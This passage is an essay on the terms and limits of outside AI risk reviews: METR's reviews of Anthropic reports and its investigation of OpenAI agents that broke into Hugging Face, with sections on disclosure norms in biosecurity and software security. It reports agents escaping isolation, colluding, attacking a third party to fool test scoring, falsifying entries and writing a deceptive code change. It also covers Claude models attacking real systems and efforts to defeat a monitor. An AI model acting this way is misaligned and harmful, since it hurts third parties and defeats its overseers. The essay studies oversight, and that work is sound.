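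METR's questions sometimes brought out facts that Anthropic had not established. In 2025 METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, similar to the one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, quotes an acknowledgement that some information became clear only in response to METR's questions.

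Anthropic also let METR interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. METR interviewed only one employee before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but it is more checking than METR did in November 2025, when it assumed that similar statements from OpenAI were true.

### Why METR published two versions

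Anthropic sent METR the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026. METR replied with a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March. METR then reviewed the revised report and published both reviews. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

The second review has nine fewer points than the first, two of them significant, mainly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR listed the points it had removed. If it had published only the second review, readers would have thought that Anthropic's original argument was stronger than it was. METR was less open in October 2025, when it published only the final version of its review. It noted in a footnote that an earlier version had raised 17 minor and six significant issues, compared with nine minor and three significant ones in the published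 version, but it did not list the issues that Anthropic had resolved.

METR published two versions of its review again in May, and METR (2026) again recommends the original. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, and called the evidence Anthropic presented inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. Once a company corrects an error like this, reviewers of the corrected report have no reason to mention it.

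A developer that comments on drafts should be able to fix mistakes the reviewer finds, but the reviewer's criticism then no longer applies and may disappear from the record. Publishing two versions lets the developer improve its report while readers can still see what was wrong with it.

### Anthropic's control over METR's text

Anthropic could redact its own reports and also had rights over what METR wrote. Under their non-disclosure agreement, METR sent its October 2025 review to Anthropic before publishing it. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the review for confidential information but was not being asked to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

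The March 2026 terms gave Anthropic a general veto as well as the right to redact sensitive information. METR said then that it wanted to move towards publication review that covered only redactions. Seven months later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could still block the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. They had started before the company announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. In a contents list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

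The next month, METR published a more extensive review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

| METR's review | What Anthropic could do to the text | What changed |
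|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review it before publication | Anthropic made no modifications |
| March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the review | METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about Opus 4.6's training |
| October 2026 | Redact any part or veto the review | METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR described the redactions that were important to its conclusions |

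The veto in March was less dangerous than it sounds, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had blocked the review, people could have asked what had happened to it. Companies had no veto over the text of the Frontier Risk Report, but a company could drop out of it unnoticed.

The November review was the hardest test of whether Anthropic would let METR publish awkward findings. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In a companion report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI itself. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports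 that METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, possibly in the largest offering ever, so it had the same kind of reason to hold back awkward findings as Boots had during its takeover.

METR still published its main conclusions, but without some of the evidence. Chan and Huamani report that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the speed-up. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk "were redacted", and says that these included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Without that analysis, readers know METR's answer on whether the acceleration will continue but can't check one of the main arguments for it.

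A right to redact "any non-public information" is also broader than the narrowly defined redactions Anthropic agreed to in its October 2026 arrangement with METR. The assessment began in August, so earlier terms may have applied to it.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now has rules on external review and redaction. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the policy since the previous risk report, including changes to "redaction scope and transparency" and to how Anthropic governs and reviews these reports.

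The policy gives a role in outside review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust may request an external review of the report but had not done so, and urges it to request one next time. METR reviewed two sections of the August report anyway, apparently through its own agreements with Anthropic. The Trust's power is useful because the request doesn't have to come from the managers whose work is under review, but it doesn't guarantee a review because the Trust doesn't have to use it.

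Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. The August list includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A promise about redaction in the policy is therefore weaker than a term in METR's contract, which Anthropic shouldn't be able to change without METR's consent.

### What readers can infer from a redaction statement

METR stated at the top of the Frontier Risk Report that, except where "explicitly noted," no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It has since included a redaction statement in its report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Other assessors are getting similar rights. According to thezvi, OpenAI's November 2026 terms let Apollo Research explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

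A clean statement shows readers that someone who saw the missing material didn't think it was important to the conclusions. The developer can still remove important evidence, but then the assessor can't honestly publish a clean statement. A qualified statement, like the one in November, shows readers that they are not seeing the full basis for a finding.

A clean statement should reassure readers less the more often the assessor would publish one, by mistake or out of leniency, when something important is missing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer removed something important. Suppose also that the assessor always publishes a clean statement when nothing important is missing, and wrongly publishes one in 10% of the cases where something is. After reading a clean statement, the reader should lower the 30% to about 4%, which is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70). If the assessor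 wrongly publishes one in half of those cases, the figure is about 18%, and if it does so in all of them, the figure stays at 30%.

The assessor's judgment of what is important therefore matters a lot, and METR describes its own as subjective. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to be trusted with this kind of role. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. METR's public criticisms of Anthropic in May and November are evidence that it doesn't simply protect the company, but they don't show how strict it was about the redactions it chose not to mention.

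Information that an assessor does not need can also matter to other researchers. METR was assessing whether a catastrophe was likely, and a researcher studying how training affects a model's honesty might need details that were unimportant to that assessment.

The statement covers only material that the assessor received and the developer then removed. If a developer never mentions a failed test, there is nothing to redact, and the statement does not reveal the omission. METR's checklist and employee interviews were meant to reduce this risk. In 2025, METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its policy related to sabotage risks, and METR had to take most of that answer on trust.

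A redaction statement gives the least protection when the developer can veto the whole report. A developer that doesn't want the public to learn that it removed important evidence can then block both the report and the statement. A company that can withdraw silently can do so before METR writes either.

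## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports dealt with potential harms, but in the summer of 2026 it investigated an actual incident. During a test of hacking ability that July, OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, found a way to communicate with each other. About 700 of them then took part in an attack that broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the findings and the terms of the investigation.

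OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and its redactions left visible gaps. But most of what readers can't learn from the report is missing because the two sides had agreed, before anyone wrote a draft, what the investigators would look at and for how long.

### The terms of the investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work at its offices that evening.

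OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Checking the first claim was outside the investigation's scope, but the agents' transcripts supported the second. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

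The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

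OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair, though the answer was always likely to shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The test's developers estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method, and METR concluded that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good.

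As usual, METR accepted free use of the models but no payment. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of API credits to have AI models read the transcripts. METR could probably have paid for these itself, since it announced that same month that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in half a year. But OpenAI also gave help that METR couldn't have bought. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process per minute to ten times its original level, and switched off the safety filters that had at first interfered with their analysis of hacking transcripts.

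OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. After the first visit, they asked how the company had put together the data it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They then pointed out gaps in the data and returned on 15 and 16 August, for six days in all.

The extra days changed what the investigators could claim. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show what share of the agents took part or how the rest behaved. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR estimated that the agents in the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on that board. If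 the work had ended on 31 July as planned, METR would have had to rely on the first set.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish a general description of the scope and terms of their work. Almost everything else they learned was non-public, so in principle OpenAI could have cut the report down to that description. Readers would still have known that an investigation had taken place and on what terms. OpenAI had also announced in July that METR would assess the agents' behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI therefore could not have withdrawn silently, an option METR had offered companies earlier that year.

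OpenAI actually cut much less. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, using angle brackets inside them to mark where they were unsure what an agent had meant.

The difference between an excerpt and a paraphrase can matter. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which shows that it knew it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent decided not to take part because the activity was malicious, but its reasoning is only paraphrased. A researcher who wanted to know why this agent refused when hundreds of others joined in would need the exact words, especially as METR found such passages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

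A cap on the number of excerpts is also an odd way to protect intellectual property, because OpenAI can remove any excerpt that gives away a secret. A cap also keeps out harmless passages and makes the investigators choose which evidence to show. The risk that competitors will train their own models to imitate the raw reasoning is a good argument against publishing 1,300 transcripts, but a weak one against publishing another seventy short excerpts. Anthropic was more open about a hacking incident of its own that summer. It released the transcript of the case that worried it most "so others can build on our analysis."

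OpenAI also removed quantities, including exactly how long the transcripts were, how much of their working budget some agents had left, and how often the test environment reset itself. METR warns that it may have rounded its counts of resets in a way that it is "intentionally not describing." OpenAI also removed part of the name that one agent chose for itself, on the grounds that it was intellectual property.

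A few omissions protect third parties and don't obviously benefit OpenAI. For example, the published text leaves out the name of a Hugging Face account, and the investigators chose not to list search terms that would identify companies not yet publicly connected with the incident.

The report's redaction statement, like the one in the Frontier Risk Report, leaves open how much the explicitly noted redactions matter. The investigators say that the missing details about the resets were not material to understanding the incident, but they say nothing similar about the context OpenAI removed on how the main model was trained and used. The causes of the behaviour in training were out of scope, so that context could be essential to explaining why the agents attacked Hugging Face and still be unimportant to the seven questions. A narrow scope therefore makes it easier to state that nothing important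 was redacted.

### Edits to tone, and the prospect of future access

In response to OpenAI's comments, which went beyond redactions, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Changes to emphasis and tone are harder to judge than corrections because they aren't marked in the published text.

METR wrote reports after the first and second visits but published only the final version, unlike with its March review of Anthropic's report. It could not simply have released the earlier ones, since at least one contained confidential material and both rested on incomplete data. But it could have asked to publish a short list of the changes it made to emphasis and tone at OpenAI's suggestion.

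The investigators also acknowledged in a footnote that, besides METR's usual concern for its relationships with AI companies, they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident. They were conscious of this throughout, and it "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

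The worry is partly for the public, who would have only the companies' own accounts if companies concluded that inviting investigators only brings them trouble. Whatever the motive, the worry makes the text gentler than it would otherwise have been, and readers can't tell where. Outsiders can usually only suspect such an influence, but in this case the investigators have confirmed that it affected their work.

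It doesn't seem to have affected the main findings much, because those are bad for OpenAI. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it, and many recognised that it was outside their task. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though only in small tests. An assessor determined to please OpenAI would have said less about this. It is more likely to have affected the surrounding language, such as the statement that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", which readers can reasonably discount.

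OpenAI also had an advantage in timing, because it could comment on the investigators' account, but they did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out. That report was partly informed by METR's work, but checking its claims was outside the investigators' remit.

### Limits that a right to publish would not remove

Suppose that OpenAI had given the investigators complete freedom to publish whatever they learned. Some gaps in the report would disappear, but most would remain:

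| What readers can't learn | Reason | Would freedom to publish have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of at least 70 excerpts | Cap on excerpts | Yes |
| Some quantities, and context on the main model's training | Redaction | Yes |
| What the agents did before 26 June and after 13 July | Dates in scope | No |
| How training produced the behaviour | Questions in scope | No |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate | Questions in scope | No |
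| Whether the main model would do worse things in other circumstances | Questions in scope, and no access to the model | No |
| How many mistakes the AI tools made when reading transcripts | Too little time for too much data | No |

The investigation's date range excluded earlier and later activity by the agents. They had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators mention both facts, which OpenAI had described at a security conference, and report what several OpenAI researchers told them about the models' general tendency to set up such boards. But the scope prevented them from investigating these events and finding out, for instance, whether the July attack was part of a larger pattern.

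OpenAI later let outside researchers study one subject close to those it had excluded. In October, METR published the results of a separate exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. The two found several new weaknesses.

The lack of access to the main model was a more basic problem. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, and it looks less like an attempt to hide something from METR because it applied to everyone. Still, it meant the investigators could read what the agents had done but could not test how the model would act in a slightly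 different situation.

Experiments of that kind can overturn a conclusion drawn from reading transcripts alone. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. At the time, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Anthropic later reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what its models claimed to believe. METR's findings about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face come largely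 from the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators could not test the main model's stated reasons in this way.

The investigators also had limited time. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents under investigation. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and its analysis often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

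Some findings are therefore less certain than they look. To find out whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended, the investigators ran automated checks on 10 to 30 transcripts. To study motives, they had AI reviewers label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The labels could overlap. Of the 100 agents, 97 seemed to want information about how the test was scored or access to the scoring program, and 89 seemed to want solutions to their tasks or records of other attempts. The reviewers judged the first motive to be the main one for about 60 agents and the second for about 30, but the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

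OpenAI originally reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. One of METR's main conclusions was that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation is more convincing, since many agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution and had worked out how to generate the answers. Corrections like this justify bringing in outside investigators, but they would have needed another week on site to test the explanation properly.

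The investigators also could no longer check details once they had left the building. For example, they describe an agent that others were pressuring to run an experiment likely to ruin the agent's own score. Its reasoning suggests that it agreed, but the investigators added the story after leaving and could not confirm whether it ran the experiment.

### Whether the investigation was independent

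After the report came out, critics objected to calling it independent. OpenAI had set the dates, held all the data, could redact the text, and could choose not to invite the investigators back. Some critics praised the three researchers and blamed OpenAI, which they thought was getting credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one.

OpenAI had too much control for the investigation to be called "independent" without qualification. The investigators ran their own analysis and reached their own conclusions, and OpenAI seems not to have changed those conclusions. But the investigators couldn't widen the scope without OpenAI's agreement, and they couldn't publish freely. "Independent analysis on terms set largely by OpenAI" would be a fairer description, and it is close to what METR discloses in the body of the report.

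In its defence, METR says that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable. OpenAI was still working out what had happened while the investigators were on site, and its staff answered their questions and collected extra data during an unusually busy period. The third visit is good evidence for this, because OpenAI could have left METR with the smaller set of transcripts. Without the investigation, the public would have had only the accounts of the two companies involved.

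All of this gave METR good reason to accept the terms, but it is a weaker defence of the terms themselves, because OpenAI could have given the same early access without capping the excerpts or keeping the right to redact anything non-public.

Some critics instead want an investigator with legal powers, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents. The NTSB can start work without an airline's permission and can subpoena records and witnesses. Aircraft manufacturers usually take part in its investigations because they know the most about their aircraft, but the agency decides what to examine and what its report concludes. Under the proposal, an AI company would have to submit to investigation whenever an incident passed a set level of severity.

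An agency like this would address the limits that a right to publish doesn't remove. It could follow the evidence back to May or forward past 13 July, and ask how training had produced the behaviour. Its investigators also wouldn't need an invitation, so they would have no reason to soften their wording to get another one.

An AI investigator should still keep some evidence secret. US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings to the public but lets it publish a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. The investigator could similarly read all of a model's raw reasoning and publish only the relevant passages. OpenAI's cap of thirty excerpts also made only some of the evidence public, but OpenAI set that limit itself, whereas the NTSB decides which parts of a cockpit recording are relevant.

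Speed is a more serious objection. METR published its report about six weeks after the last attack, but a full NTSB investigation commonly takes a year or more, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. The NTSB partly makes up for the delay by issuing a short preliminary report, usually within about a month. An AI agency could do the same, and its early report would resemble METR's, with basic facts about what happened and little about the causes.

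Even with legal powers, an agency would also need AI tools to read a thousand enormous transcripts, and it would want tools that did not come from the company under investigation. Using a competitor's model would mean sending OpenAI's raw transcripts to that competitor. The safest option is probably a model with published weights that the agency runs on its own machines, even if it analyzes transcripts less well than GPT-5.6 Sol.

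Any such law would also need a threshold for which incidents to investigate. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents at the major developers acted against their users' intentions, and an agency could hardly investigate every one in depth. A break-in at another company would be an easy case to include, since the victim never agreed to take part in a test.

### METR's proposal and its agreement with Anthropic

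On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had set out how it thought incidents should be investigated. It wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder, METR divides the questions for an investigation into two groups. The first covers what the agents did, including whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers the causes, such as whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

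The first six questions in the OpenAI investigation have close equivalents in this proposal, but the agreement left out the second group, which concerns causes. To answer those questions, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. It would also help to retrain a model without certain data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and it sees a place for narrower investigations that give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was of this narrower kind.

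METR's next agreement was more ambitious. On 9 September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its hacking incidents, which by then numbered four:

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, from September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts of relevant incidents | About 1,300, almost all from the week of the attack | "Wide-ranging" access, including outside the period of the incidents |
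| Staff | Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

Access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents is perhaps the biggest improvement, because it would allow METR to look for a pattern, which the OpenAI agreement ruled out. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but METR has no right to an extension without Anthropic's consent.

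The investigation was useful before METR published anything. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Its staff found those runs in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and discovered the fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Having to hand over the records gave Anthropic a reason to look again, though it might have discovered the gap anyway.

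In the passage announcing the agreement, Anthropic describes METR's time and access but not who would control the final text. Such control was in dispute in the following weeks. In October, a Reuters story carried by NDTV reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations. METR had just asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be transparent about redactions and limits on access.

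When Anthropic then agreed to host METR staff, it gave up any veto over findings on "risks, incidents and practices". METR promised to disclose in its report any limits on the work, including its scope and access. The word "incidents" suggests that the same terms could cover the hacking investigation, but Anthropic had signed the agreement for that investigation a month earlier and may have kept broader rights under it.

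METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Anthropic incidents by late November 2026. Its 5 November report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models is a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* points out. METR's list of updates doesn't include a report on the incidents, but this is weak evidence because the list also leaves out the August report on OpenAI. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR may have needed an extension, or the two sides may still be settling what METR can publish.

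## Hazardous results: the bird flu papers and biological and cyber tests of AI models

OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how much of its agents' reasoning METR could quote, so that limit protected OpenAI. Hazardous results need limits that protect the public, although these also help a developer that wants to avoid bad publicity. Biology and computer security differ mainly in who decides what to hold back and for how long.

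### The request to remove methods from the bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to predict how flu behaves in humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent his to *Nature*.

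Ehrlich (2014) recounts in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns. The US health department then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, for advice. Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member.

The board wanted the journals to publish the main conclusion, that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, but to leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the vote was unanimous. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December 2011. The board had never asked for such cuts before, and in 2005 it had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

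CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reports the reasoning of Paul Keim, the board's chair. He thought the world needed to know that the virus could become more dangerous. He also expected the details to leak eventually, but hoped a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start.

Fouchier disagreed. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he argued that countries with infected birds needed the details to recognise dangerous mutations and stamp out those outbreaks quickly. He also thought terrorists had much easier options.

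The board had no legal authority over publication, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, and NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) calls its recommendations non-binding. The government promised to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the omitted details, and both journals made their cooperation depend on that promise. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted a written, public plan under which every responsible scientist who asked for the information would get it. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

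In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted a year.

### Why the board changed its advice

The plan to share the details with selected scientists never worked. Officials told the board in March 2012 that they had not yet found a way to do it. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that there was no good international system for getting the details to the people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to run one.

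In February, a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva ended with a call to publish both papers in full. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* names Keim and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the experiments, as participants who did not support the call.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, along with new data on how the virus was evolving in nature and a classified security briefing. One author had clarified that the altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. On Fouchier's paper, it voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the reasons on each side:

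| Issue | Majority | Minority, on Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the paper soon? | No, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and airborne | Yes, because they seemed to be both |
| Would the details help public health? | Yes, they might improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, and they might draw attention away from more important mutations in nature |
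| Would secrecy damage international cooperation? | Yes, other countries might think the US was holding back useful information | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of sharing would take time |

Both groups could use the same test, under which the board supports unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risk is so great that no benefit could justify it. Their main disagreement was about what the altered viruses could do.

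If Berns is right, though, some members may have voted for full publication because they had no workable alternative, rather than because they thought the details were safe. The board expected that there would soon be other findings that only selected researchers and officials should see, and it urged the government to build a system for sharing them.

The health secretary and the NIH director accepted the recommendations in April. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that Fouchier also needed a Dutch government export licence to submit his paper, and that he received the licence on 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, after more than eight months of controversy.

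The advisory board made recommendations, the US government endorsed them, and the journals decided what to print. Ehrlich describes journal editors as arbiters "by default", because nobody else had the job. The Dutch government could legally stop one of the papers, but it had not done the research and had no product to protect.

The bird flu scientists and their funder had reasons to want the findings published, so the board mainly had to guard against publishing too much. An AI developer, by contrast, usually wants dangerous findings about its model kept private. Whoever reviews such a finding has to keep dangerous details from being released and also stop the developer from using those details as an excuse to withhold the conclusion.

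### Fixed repair periods in computer security

Security researchers routinely deal with companies that have a stake in their findings. When they find a flaw in a program, they usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor (the program's maker) privately, give it a fixed period to repair the flaw, and then publish.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users can install the fix first. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days. Under its July 2025 policy, the team also names the vendor and product about a week after reporting a flaw, and says when the 90 days will end. The public therefore knows that a report exists before the details are published, much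 as it would with a public register of AI assessments.

Other organisations choose different periods. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes after 45 days.

The vendor is often the best judge of how long a repair will take, but publication will also embarrass it. Without a deadline, it can keep saying that it needs more time, and an outsider will find this hard to disprove. Boots did much the same with its objections to Betty Dong's thyroid study. Under a fixed deadline, the researchers publish unless they have a good reason to wait, so the vendor can't delay publication just by failing to act.

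A researcher may publish a flaw before the vendor has repaired it, and attackers can then use it. But attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and users who know about it can at least take precautions. Vendors would also be under no pressure to meet a deadline if researchers extended it every time they missed it.

This procedure suits some hazardous AI results well, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A repair to a closed model reaches every user at once, so nobody needs 30 days to install it. The deadline for a jailbreak could therefore be shorter than Project Zero's, at least when the repair requires only a new filter and not a retrained model. If a model finds a flaw in another company's software, the assessor should notify that company, and the AI developer has no good claim to decide the timing.

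Biological information is different because nobody can patch it. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous will still work after 90 days, so an assessor may have to withhold it permanently. The 90-day deadline can still apply to the finding that a model can supply such a method. That finding is urgent if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, because it can't recall copies afterwards.

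### What SecureBio publishes

SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks before their release. It has published its own reports on some of these assessments, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When it considers public disclosure appropriate, it publishes a report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer doesn't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

The organisation controls its own methods, analysis and text. It shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, which it then removes. Under its published principles, developers may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

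SecureBio treats hazards separately from business secrets. It withholds biological information that falls within the BioTIER refusal set, which, as its name suggests, covers material that a model should refuse to provide. It may also withhold information after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. The developer therefore doesn't decide what counts as a biological hazard. A written list also makes it harder for SecureBio to invent a hazard to justify withholding something, although its principles don't name the people it consults or give readers a way to challenge a decision.

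If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. These practices build on AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators.

SecureBio also withholds the solutions to its private tests from developers, and it reports overall scores so that they can't train a model to do well on particular tasks. It shares some of its questions with no outside organisation. It does this to protect the test, regardless of whether the questions are dangerous. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, recommends similar precautions, because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability they are meant to measure.

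However, a principle that SecureBio adopts for itself doesn't bind a developer. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, for example, SecureBio needs approval to publish. If Anthropic refused to approve an unfavourable report, SecureBio could decline further work, but it would have no right to publish unless its contract included the same principle.

### Withheld details under STREAM

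Developers also publish results of their own biological tests in system cards, or model reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what these reports should contain. It has 28 criteria, and a reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

The standard covers benchmark tests, which give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks. Developers should state, for example, how many questions they used, who wrote the marking scheme, which version of the model they tested and how well human experts did. They should also say what score would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose that score before running the test.

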